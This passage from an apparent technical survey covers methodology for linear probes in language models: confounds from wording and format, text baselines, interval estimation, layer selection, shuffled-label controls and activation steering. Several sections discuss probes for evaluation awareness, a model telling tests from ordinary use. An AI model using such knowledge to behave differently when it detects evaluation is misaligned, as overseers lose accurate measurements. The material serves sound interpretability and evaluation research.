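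Armstrong and colleagues also compared directions from three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, the biology questions of MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and TruthfulQA, which sets true answers against common misconceptions. Most cosines between the directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They concluded that models represent several kinds of correctness in separate subspaces.

Noise could have produced much of this. In Llama, two directions for the same benchmark from separate sets of 50 questions would have a cosine of at most 0.38, and the MMLU direction came from only 10 to 30 questions. The transfer results also fit badly with separate subspaces. The ARC direction raised accuracy on MMLU biology by about 20 points in Qwen and Gemma, while the direction built from MMLU's own questions added nothing in Qwen and 8 points in Gemma. Transfer to TruthfulQA was much weaker, with the ARC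 direction adding only 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for directions built from TruthfulQA's own questions.

That gap could come from wording rather than from a second concept of correctness. TruthfulQA's true answers may be worded differently from its false ones, for instance by denying something the question assumes, and the class-mean direction would include that difference.

### Negation, difficulty and instructions

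In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the statements used to find a truth direction. They trained logistic probes at every layer of four models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest statements were like "The city of Paris is in France", while others were negated, required counting or stated the result of a calculation.

Probes for the simple statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near zero in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

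A direction can do this if it includes something like the "close association" between a city and its country, which accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. Let $g$ be the shift that truth causes in both kinds of statement and $p$ the shift that changes sign with negation. The class-mean directions are then

$$\delta_{\text{plain}} = g + p, \qquad \delta_{\text{negated}} = g - p.$$

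If $g$ and $p$ are at right angles, the dot product of the two directions is $\|g\|^2 - \|p\|^2$. A probe built on plain statements therefore works on negated ones if $g$ is longer than $p$, and reverses true and false if $g$ is shorter.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each shift explains. At layer 7 it was about 0.38 for $p$ and 0.1 for $g$. At layer 12 both explained about a third, and in later layers $g$ explained more. If we read these shares as squared lengths, the formula predicts reversed rankings before layer 12 and correct ones after it. The probes' results match this only roughly, because logistic weights aren't class means. Still, a thousand more plain statements at layer 7 would only have improved the estimate of $g+p$.

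Harder statements changed the direction too. A probe trained to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities are in a given country reached an AUROC of 0.82, so truth was decodable. A probe trained on the two-city version, which doesn't really require counting, reached only 0.57 on the same task. For arithmetic, a probe trained on single operations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts at layer 25, but did much worse on sums with two or three operations. Harder statements were also longer, so Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length contributed.

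The prompt also affected the directions. When "Is the following correct?" came before each statement and "Answer:" came after it, the directions for the simple factual tasks were almost at right angles to those from bare statements. With the question but without "Answer:", they were close to the originals, so asking the model to judge does not explain the shift by itself. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence and keeping "Answer:" also moved the directions, though less than the full prompt did. The words around a statement can therefore move a truth direction even when the facts and labels stay the same.

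### One wording and any number of tasks

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how wording affects class-mean directions for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. All 36 combinations used identical task texts, so only the framing differed.

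Directions computed from the same pair of framings on two separate sets of tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. A direction computed from a single task reached a cosine of 0.99 with the full direction. But directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees.

About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary one. If we treat the framings as random draws from a larger pool, we can work out what more of them would buy. With one of each, even unlimited tasks leave a cosine of about 0.53 with the common direction. Averaging over $k$ evaluation framings crossed with $k$ ordinary ones gives

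$$\sqrt{\frac{0.273}{0.273 + 0.714/k}},$$

which is 0.83 for the six of each that Noël used. A cosine of 0.9 would take about 11 of each.

The framing also changed the conclusions about models. When Noël changed only the ordinary framing, the correlation between model size and probe score across four Qwen 2.5 models ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Of all 36 combinations, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results fell within this range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each framing gave similar slopes on separate halves of the scoring set, so the reversals aren't just noise in the test items.

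Noël also estimated the share of score variation that reflects lasting differences between models. This share was 0.018 with one pair of framings. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54.

These numbers come from a deliberately uniform set of items. In another study's prompt set, where the items varied in form, a single item gave a cosine of just 0.14, although the directions from two halves of the set still had a cosine of 0.93 with each other. Varied items make a direction noisier when there are few of them, but the noise comes from differences in wording whose effect would remain as bias in a uniform set.

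### Matched pairs and their limits

Matched pairs cancel whatever the two texts share. Armstrong and colleagues used them to cancel the content of the question, and Noël used them to cancel the whole task. Neither could cancel the effect of the words that differ, because those words make one text positive and the other negative. Closer matching reduces the sampling error and removes some confounds, but the result can still be a very precise estimate of the effect of one particular edit.

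Averaging over many different edits for the same concept reduces the part of the shift that belongs to a single phrase. For example, "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "This question is from an exam" both indicate a test but share few words. Averaging doesn't reduce the effect of anything all the edits have in common, such as more formal language in the test prompts.

### Balancing opposites

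A stronger remedy is to include examples in which the confound points the other way. In an equal mixture of plain and negated statements, $p$ cancels and leaves $g$, but only if the confound's effect is the same size in both groups. Suppose $g$ is $(1, 0)$, and the confound adds $(0, 2)$ in plain statements but $(0, -1)$ in negated ones. The average is then $(1, 0.5)$, which is about 27 degrees away from $g$.

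Negated statements also help to separate truth from likelihood. In a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* reported that the truth of negated statements correlates negatively with the probability Llama 2 70B gives them, at −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for Spanish translations. A direction for likely text should therefore rank false negated statements above true ones, yet truth probes often still worked on them. But adding negated statements to the training data usually made probes for a smaller model slightly worse on other plain statements, so balancing the data for one property can reduce accuracy elsewhere.

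Studies of evaluation awareness often compare benchmark questions with casual requests from users, which differ in both format and purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) added casual prompts from a test of conversation and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, so that each purpose appeared in both formats. The probes were logistic and used last-token activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as an evaluation at layer 24.

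| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a conversation test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format, even though Devbunova had matched the lengths of the prompts in the two training groups. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone didn't make the probe classify them as evaluations.

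Devbunova's data are not enough to support the conclusion that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept, because its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. It could have learned to recognise the conversation test by its dialogue style and the rewritten requests by traces of the rewriting. When Devbunova tried it on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of prompts for testing safety, it classified none of their prompts as an evaluation.

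Balancing also can't separate two concepts that a model represents along overlapping directions. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used 1,280 syllogisms, half with conclusions that are true in the real world and half with false ones. They computed class-mean directions for logical validity and, from separate prompts, for plausibility. The cosine between the two directions was 0.48 to 0.64 in two Qwen models. The cosines between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated judgments were between −0.17 and 0.13.

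The classes came from each model's own answers instead of the true labels, because the aim was to find the direction for what the model judges to be valid. But the models were biased towards calling plausible arguments valid, so the classes were no longer balanced for plausibility. If the four combinations of validity and plausibility were equally common, then based on the accuracies for Qwen 2.5 32B, about 68% of the arguments it called valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid.

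Overlapping representations explain the high cosines better than this imbalance, which is probably not the main cause. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the two shares would have been about 55% and 45%, yet the directions stayed about as close. If the representations overlap, a validity probe would respond to plausibility even with balanced classes. That response may be correct for a probe meant to follow the model's own judgment.

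### Baselines that see only the text

Researchers train a second classifier on the text alone to find out how much of the probe's accuracy surface features could explain. This classifier usually counts words or short sequences of characters and gives more weight to rare ones, a scheme called TF-IDF. If it does as well as the probe, results on that dataset can't show that the activations contain anything beyond wording.

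Simple classifiers that use only the words of a text often do nearly as well as probes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained such classifiers on single words and word pairs to detect malicious requests. Their accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, which was close to the probes' accuracy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes with text classifiers on sycophantic answers. The probe's AUROC was higher by only 0.01 to 0.03 for a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model.

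In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations outperformed the best prompt-based baseline by at most about three points at predicting whether an answer would be correct. The baseline could use the question's category, and some categories were much harder than others. On obscure questions alone, the activations did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. The paper points out that a model need not represent whether its answers match the world, but its activations must encode a refusal at some stage because refusing is the model's own decision.

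A probe and a text baseline can perform equally well for different reasons, so a match doesn't prove that the probe relies on surface features. A probe can also beat the baseline by a wide margin while detecting nothing more than the topic. Word counts leave out word order and layout, and a classifier that starts from raw counts needs many examples to learn that two words mean the same thing, whereas the model's activations already reflect such similarities.

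One can also compute a class-mean direction for each suspected confound and compare it with the main direction, as in the test for sentence length. This works only for confounds that someone has thought of and can label.

### Tests on differently built data

Testing the probe on data built differently can expose confounds that nobody listed in advance. The test set should keep the intended difference between the classes and change as much else as possible, including the source, format and vocabulary.

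*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests both probes and text-only classifiers on prompts from collections they were not trained on. It trains each probe and classifier once on XSTest, 450 prompts that include harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Each then scores 2,474 new prompts, 1,974 from OR-Bench and 500 from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The text-only results show how well a classifier can do on the new prompts from wording alone.

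Armstrong and colleagues also tried their direction on a model's own answers to questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA. Choosing the answer that the direction scored highest out of five got 35.3% right, slightly fewer than the 36.0% from the model's single most likely answer. Perfect choices among the five would have got 46.7% right. They suggest that the direction did poorly because the model's answers were too unlike the short options used to build it.

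*How well do truth probes generalise?* tested about 1,500 probes for Llama 2 13B on 18 datasets. It scored each probe by dividing its accuracy on a new dataset by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 upwards, 36% of the probes scored above 80%. The best was a class-mean probe trained on questions about the topic of encyclopedia entries, which averaged 92.8%. Covariance-corrected probes did better than class-mean probes on the dataset they were trained on and worse on the others.

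These percentages overstate how well the probes transfer, because guessing would also score well above zero. On a yes-or-no dataset where the best probe reaches 90% accuracy, guessing gets 50%, which is already 56% of the best probe's accuracy. Many of the datasets also put the answer at the end of a similar prompt, and the probes transferred best between datasets that shared a prompt style.

A probe may fail on new data because the threshold has moved, the concept lies along another direction there, or the probe relied on a confound. The AUROC separates the first case from the other two. To investigate the other two, a researcher can build a new direction from labelled examples of the new data. If the new direction works well where the old one failed, as it did for statements that require counting, the property is decodable there and the old direction was too narrow or mixed with something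 else.

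## Small test sets, choice of layer, and negative results

A probe's test accuracy is an estimate from a sample. A probe that classifies 32 of 40 independent test items correctly scores 80%, but the 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 65% to 90%. The score can also be too high because the researcher picked the best of many layers, or too low because of how the data were split. If the probe does no better than chance, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

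### The precision of a test score

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ items is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 32 correct out of 40, this gives 68% to 92%. For 40 out of 40, it gives 100% to 100%, even though a probe that sometimes errs can still get all 40 items right.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many small test sets with known accuracies to see how often such intervals contain the truth. With 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with $z = 1.96$ is

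$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval is 65% to 90% for 32 correct out of 40, and 91% to 100% for 40 out of 40. Narrowing the first interval to about five points either side of 80% takes roughly 250 items. These figures assume that the items are independent. Test statements that share a topic provide less information than independent ones, as they do when we estimate a direction.

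Repeating the split doesn't create new items. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) demonstrates this with a classifier that was optimal by construction and needed no training. Its measured accuracy still varied widely between small datasets, so the variation could only come from the test items.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used the last prompt token's activation to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. A logistic probe had an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks, with a 95% interval of ±0.008. That interval describes how much the average depends on the splits. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is larger, about ±0.03 by a standard approximation for 178 passes and 266 failures. Even so, the probe did far better than prompt length alone, which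 had an AUROC of 0.657.

Comparing two probes on one small test set is even harder, because only the items on which they disagree provide evidence about which is better. Suppose one probe scores 80% and another 70% on the same 40 items, and the first is right on six of the eight items where they disagree. If the probes were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time.

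### The best of 32 layers

Suppose we test a probe at each of a model's 32 layers on 40 balanced items, and no layer carries any information about the property. Each probe's accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. A single probe reaches 65% about 4% of the time. But if the 32 results are independent, at least one reaches 65% in 73% of experiments, and the best layer scores 66% on average.

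In a real model, the layers' scores are correlated. Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each one only adds to the same running total, so their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If all 32 probes gave identical answers, picking the best would not raise the score. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.8, the gain from picking the best would be $\sqrt{1-0.8} \approx 0.45$ times what it is for independent layers, and the best layer would average about 57%. Correlation doesn't make any single score more precise, though, and all the layers can score too high by chance on the same test set.

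The gain also shrinks as the test set grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this gain for probes at 12 layers per model. Accuracy at the best layer was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than at a layer chosen on other data, depending on the task.

The choice of layer can matter more when the test data differ from the training data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical statements in textbook style and tested them in other styles. The average loss in AUROC was 0.095 when the best layer for each style was chosen on the test data, and 0.160 when one layer was chosen on textbook data alone. Part of that difference may arise because some layers transfer better than others, but finding those layers would have required labels in the new style.

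### Nested selection and grouped splits

The simplest cure is to choose the layer on examples that play no part in the final test, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their three sets of tasks. Nested selection does this without permanently giving up a third of the data:

1. Set aside one part of the data as the outer test set.
2. Split the rest again, and use these inner splits to choose the layer and any penalty.
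3. Refit the probe on all the data outside the outer test set.
4. Score it once on the outer test set, then repeat with a different part set aside.

Nested selection avoids the inflated scores that can come from choosing a layer. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* tested it on pure noise and found that both nested selection and a plain train/test split scored at chance for every sample size. Scores were too high only when the training and test data had been pooled at some stage.

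The score from nested selection evaluates the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than a particular layer. Di Cicco tried layers 29 to 36, and the inner splits chose layer 30 in 16 of the 50 outer splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The choice hardly affected the AUROC, so these data don't show that the model represents correctness at layer 30 in particular.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used a class-mean probe in its inner step to compare all 32 layers of a model on the training data. It kept both members of each matched pair in the same part of the data.

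Keeping related examples on the same side of the split between training and test data prevents a different error. If statements about Paris appear in both sets, a probe can score well by recognising Paris. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed hundreds of closely similar activations from each chain of reasoning, so they split the data by question to avoid testing a probe on a chain it was trained on.

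*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* combines the two precautions. It divides its training prompts into eight groups, keeping prompts with the same alarming words together. In each round it holds out one group and uses class means from the other seven to choose the layer. The chosen layer ranged from 27 to 45 in one model. Any two rounds share six of their seven training groups, so the eight scores aren't independent, and the paper warns that its intervals are too narrow.

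### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A permutation test shows what the whole procedure would score if the labels were meaningless. We shuffle the labels, rerun everything and record the score. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + B}.$$

The rerun has to include every choice the researcher made. *Excess Separability* (2026) takes the maximum over layers within each shuffle, so the best layer in the real data is compared with the best layer from each shuffle. In the example with 32 independent layers, the shuffled maxima would average 66%, so a real maximum of 68% would be unremarkable.

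When examples come in groups, their labels should be shuffled by group, because shuffling them one by one destroys the resemblance within a group and can make the shuffled scores vary too little. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) draws one random relabelling of its four labels for each scenario and applies it to every example from that scenario. In one test, it also chooses the penalty again in each of the 1,000 shuffles.

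A permutation test catches overfitting and hidden selection but not confounds. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to sentence length as well as to sentiment, so a probe that detects only length will pass.

Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise labels for individual words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and remembering their tags.

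| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task, where each word has a fixed random label. Their linear and neural network probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have got most of its score by memorising words. The linear probe could also memorise a good deal. Ordinary shuffling would miss this, because it can give the same word different labels in different places, so remembering the word doesn't help on test data.

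Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Part of the first layer's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from how easily a probe can identify words there.

For a truth probe, a comparable control would give each city a random label and use it for all statements about that city. Putting different cities in the training and test sets prevents the probe from scoring well by memorizing a label for each city. Neither method helps against a confound such as format or length, which can be the same for training and test cities.

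Controls can also help interpret measurements other than accuracy. In the study of distilled models, the class-mean direction for harmful requests rotated by 31 to 35 degrees when a model was retrained on another model's reasoning. But 38 control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety such as whether the prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was little evidence of a change specific to safety.

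### Why a probe can score below chance

A probe with nothing to detect should score about 50% on balanced data, but *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post about LLaMA-2-13B, reports some probes that scored lower. The logistic probes were trained on a random 80% of two sets of statements about cities, one plain and one negated, with 1,500 statements each. With 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, a linear rule can fit almost any labels. The low scores came from a version of the model with shuffled weights, which could still distinguish words but could no longer distinguish true statements from false ones.

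Readers asked how a probe could do worse than guessing. The explanation in the comments was that the training and test sets were not independent, because both came from one small balanced dataset.

Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and two randomly chosen ones are in the test set. Suppose also that the probe has learned only whether the statements about India in the training set were mostly true or mostly false.

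| The two test statements | Probability | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2/9 | 3 true, 5 false | 0% |
| Both false | 2/9 | 5 true, 3 false | 0% |
| One of each | 5/9 | 4 true, 4 false | 50% |

The average accuracy is 28%. Whenever "India" is associated with "true" in the training part, it must be associated with "false" in the remainder, because the full set has no association between "India" and either label. The effect weakens as the groups grow. With 100 statements about India, the same rule would average about 42%.

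Suppose a word is equally common in true and false statements overall, and the split puts 80% of each class in training. If the word's average is $D$ higher in the true training statements than in the false ones, it must be $4D$ lower in the true test statements than in the false ones. A class-mean probe gives the word a weight of $D$, so the word's contribution to the gap between the two classes' average test scores is $D \times (-4D) = -4D^2$. This contribution is never positive, and the sum across words can offset a real signal, so a probe could score 50% even when a signal is present.

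Neuroscientists have met the same problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four brain scans, each measuring conditions A and B once. A comes first in scans 1 and 2, and B comes first in scans 3 and 4. The measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition, so A and B both average 15.

If we hold out scan 1, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other three scans, so the nearest-mean rule assigns high values to A. But in scan 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so the rule gets both wrong. The same happens when we hold out each of the other scans, so the accuracy is 0%.

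This split kept each scan intact, so grouping alone isn't enough. The order of trials was balanced across the whole dataset but not within each part. Holding out one scan of each order restores the balance and gives 50% every time. Keeping all ten statements about India in the same part also works, as does putting equal numbers of true and false ones in each part. One commenter on the forum post suggested drawing both parts with replacement from the full dataset, which removes the forced opposition but lets the same statement appear in both parts.

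As a general check, Görgen and colleagues propose running the complete analysis on variables from the experimental design instead of the measurements. Here, a classifier given only the trial number has an accuracy of 0% where it should have 50%, which exposes the fault before anyone has collected data. Shuffling labels within each country would similarly expose the bias in the truth data, because it preserves the balance that causes the bias, but shuffling across the whole dataset would not.

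### What a failed probe shows

A score near chance on a fair test has at least three possible explanations. The property may be absent from the activations, the probe may be the wrong kind, or there may be too little data, which is easy to underestimate as a cause.

If the true difference in the earlier 4,096-dimensional example had length 2 instead of 4, the population direction would classify 84% of activations correctly. The table shows how often a class-mean probe would beat chance at the 5% level, which requires 26 correct out of 40 or 217 out of 400.

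| Training examples per class | Expected accuracy | Beats chance with 40 test items | Beats chance with 400 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 17% | 79% |
| 500 | 67% | 68% | Over 99% |
| 5,000 | 80% | 99% | Over 99% |

These percentages are the power of the test, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. With 50 training examples per class and 40 test items, five out of six experiments would miss a property that is quite easy to decode with enough data. More test items help show that the 56% is not due to chance, but they don't bring it closer to 84%.

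Di Cicco also set out to find a direction for successful repairs, cases where the model fixed its own failed code. Of 266 tasks the model failed at first, it repaired only 14 on its next attempt. Fourteen positive examples were too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether one exists.

A positive control tests the procedure on something that the activations should contain. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) used one when investigating whether a model represents the path it doesn't choose. Gemma-4-31B-it read descriptions of small symbolic mazes and chose between two actions. Sion took the model's 5,376-dimensional activation just before the answer and probed it for the state that would continue the rejected path.

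The control tested whether a probe could identify the first state on the chosen path, a much easier task because the prompt names that state explicitly. The probe had to pick from twelve candidates, so chance accuracy was 8% rather than 50%. The control used a fitted probe, which matched the activation against a vector for each candidate, rather than a class-mean probe. Sion required an accuracy of 0.80 on this control before interpreting any failure on the real question.

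| Training cases | Accuracy on the control |
|---|---|
| About 218 | 0.394 |
| 421 | 0.621 |
| 852 | 0.752 |

All three scores are far above chance, but even 852 cases fell short of the requirement. On the real question, choosing between two possible continuations, the probe scored 0.479, against 0.5 for chance. Without the control, this result would have looked like evidence that the model doesn't represent the rejected path, but Sion classified it as inconclusive.

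The choice of layer had made the problem worse. Sion had first chosen layer 56 using scores on the real question, which were all close to chance, so the choice was largely random. The control scored only 0.399 there, against 0.752 at layer 40. In a larger follow-up, Sion used the control to choose the layer and tested on new mazes. The control then scored 0.886, and a second control, the continuation of the chosen path, scored 0.756.

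The rejected continuation still scored only 0.521, with an interval of 0.480 to 0.557. This failure is more informative because it suggests that a strong signal of the kind this probe can detect is unlikely, although an advantage of a few points would also fit the data. Sion estimated that another test on 600 groups of mazes would have a power of only about 0.35 if the true advantage were 0.02, and decided not to run it.

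The study also nearly used the wrong chance level. Its mazes came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and the original plan counted a pair as a success if the probe got both right. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time, but a probe that always gives opposite answers to the two mazes would succeed 50% of the time by guessing. In simulations, such a probe passed under the original rule every time. Sion replaced the rule with accuracy on single mazes and a test that treats each group of related mazes as one unit.

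A positive control should be about as hard to detect as the property in question. Detecting the language of a text, for example, would be weak evidence that the same setup could detect a subtle lie. Another option is to add a vector to half of the activations, vary its length, and find the shortest length that the procedure can detect.

### Properties that leave the means equal

Class-mean probes also fail when the two classes have the same average activation, and more data does not help. The population direction is then zero, so the direction computed from any sample is pure sampling error.

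The standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two features is present. If each coordinate is 1 when its feature is present and −1 when it is absent, the positives are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the negatives are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. If all four points are equally common, both classes have mean $(0,0)$.

Switching to another linear probe doesn't solve this. The covariance correction multiplies $\delta$ by a matrix, and $\delta$ is zero, so the result is zero. For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss at zero weights is proportional to $\delta$, so it is also zero. The loss has no other minimum, so training gives zero weights. Some lines classify three of the four points correctly, but minimising the loss doesn't find them.

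A linear probe can detect XOR if the model computes it and represents it along its own direction, because the class means then differ along that direction. The forum post reported such directions in LLaMA-2-13B, even for combinations with no obvious use. A commenter who tried another model decoded the two separate features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. That is no better than the best straight line can do at separating the four combinations of the two features.

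A researcher who suspects that a label is the XOR of two features can hold one feature fixed. Among examples where the first feature is present, XOR is the absence of the second, so the class means differ. Similarly, if truth shifted plain and negated statements in exactly opposite directions, a class-mean probe would find nothing in an equal mixture of the two but would work on either kind alone.

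Classes can also share a mean and differ in spread. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron whose activation is consistently high for hate speech but highly variable for other text. The paper's test, which doesn't require the means to differ, compares the difference between two classes' covariance matrices with the differences produced by randomly regrouping the sentences.

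A difference in spread can raise a linear classifier's accuracy above chance even when the class means are equal. Suppose two classes have the same mean on one coordinate, with variances of 1 and 9. Assigning everything more than 1.57 above the mean to the wider class gives a balanced accuracy of 62%, although the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Görgen and colleagues found a similar effect in brain scans of people pressing buttons. They had averaged 12 left presses but 3 right presses per scan, which made the right-hand averages noisier. A linear classifier then distinguished left from right all over the brain, including in the first two seconds, before blood flow could have responded. With 12 presses of each kind, the early effect disappeared.

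Differences that vary from case to case can cancel in the same way. Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled each activation in a chain of reasoning by whether copying it into a run without reasoning made the model answer correctly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their probe for this label had an average AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.52 on questions about causes. Directions built separately for each of those questions from the same activations nevertheless raised accuracy to 86%. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task generally gave no improvement. These results are consistent with a difference that points a different way for each question. However, a direction built from activations already known to produce the right answer may simply contain that answer.

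## Whether changing activations along the direction changes the output

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe detects, researchers edit the model's activations and measure the effect on its output. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to an activation $x$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Another edit removes the component of $x$ along $v$. If a model uses a direction to distinguish true statements from false ones, adding that direction should make the model treat false statements as true, and subtracting it should make the model treat true statements as false.

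### Why the class-mean direction is a safe choice

EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a theorem by Nora Belrose that supports using the class-mean direction for such edits. Suppose the later layers compute a linear score for a concept from $x$, $\eta(x) = \beta\cdot x + c$, with unknown weights. The theorem states that if this score predicts our labels better than a constant would, then $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$, where $\delta$ is the population class-mean direction. This holds even if the labels contain mistakes or describe a concept slightly different from the model's own.

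The proof works for any loss, such as the logistic loss, that is convex in the score and never rises when a positive example's score goes up or a negative example's score goes down. Suppose that $\beta\cdot\delta \le 0$, so the positive examples score no higher on average than the negative ones.

1. Replace every example's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, its average can't rise (this is Jensen's inequality).
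2. Replace both class averages with the overall average. No positive score falls and no negative score rises, so the loss can't rise here either.
3. Every example now has the same score. The original predictor was therefore no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

The converse also holds. Any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$ beats a constant once we choose a suitable scale and offset.

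An edit of length one along $u$ changes the score by $\beta\cdot u$. If $u$ points along the class-mean direction $\delta$, the score rises for every readout $\beta$ that the assumption allows. Along any other $u$, the edit lowers the score for some allowed readout, so the class-mean direction gives the best worst-case change in score.

In the two-dimensional example, $\delta = (2, 0)$ and the corrected direction is $(0.78, -0.62)$. Suppose a model's readout has weights $(0.2, 1)$ and predicts the labels with 57% accuracy. Moving the activations one unit along $\delta$ raises the model's score by 0.2, while moving them one unit along the corrected direction lowers it by 0.47, even though the corrected direction classifies better than $\delta$.

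*Representation Surgery* (2024) gives another reason to add $\delta$. Among edits that apply a linear map and a shift, shifting one class by the difference of means makes the two class means equal with the smallest mean squared change. Belrose's theorem then implies that no linear score can predict the class better than a constant.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a linear readout, but an edited activation passes through many nonlinear layers before it affects the output. The same edit could raise the probability of an answer on one prompt and lower it on another.

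The theorem also sets no minimum effect size. A readout can outperform a constant predictor while being almost orthogonal to $\delta$, so the guaranteed change can be arbitrarily small. It doesn't limit side effects either. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) treats those as a separate optimisation problem and derives an edit that changes a target concept while disturbing the rest of the output distribution as little as possible.

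A third limit, which matters most for small samples, is that the guarantee holds for the population direction $\delta$, not for an estimate of it. Every allowed readout is less than 90 degrees from $\delta$. The estimate from 50 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions is 73 degrees from $\delta$, so it is certain to have a positive dot product only with readouts within 17 degrees of $\delta$. The typical case is much better than this worst case. In about 2% of samples, the estimate would have a negative dot product with a readout that predicts the labels with 58% accuracy. That rises to about 27% for a readout with 52% accuracy.

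Removing a component requires a more accurate estimate of the direction. Removing the component along the population direction makes the class means equal. Using the estimate from 50 examples per class leaves 95% of the length of $\delta$, and a good probe could still classify 97% of the edited activations correctly. If the model's output doesn't change after such a removal, that is little evidence about whether the output depends on the difference between the class means.

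The assumption about labels is weak enough that more than one readout can satisfy it. If the true statements in a dataset are also the more plausible ones, a readout for plausibility predicts the labels too, and adding $\delta$ raises it along with any readout for truth. A successful edit therefore can't show which of the two the model used.

### Steering truth judgments in LLaMA-2

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark ran the best-known comparison of class-mean and logistic directions for editing activations. Their datasets included statements about cities, Spanish translations and comparisons of numbers, with negated or reversed versions of each. They also used less tidy collections of claims from earlier work.

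They first tested whether the probes transferred to a different kind of statement. Probes trained on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, with either method. Class means generalised about as well as logistic regression in these two models but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model, so there was little reason to prefer either method on accuracy.

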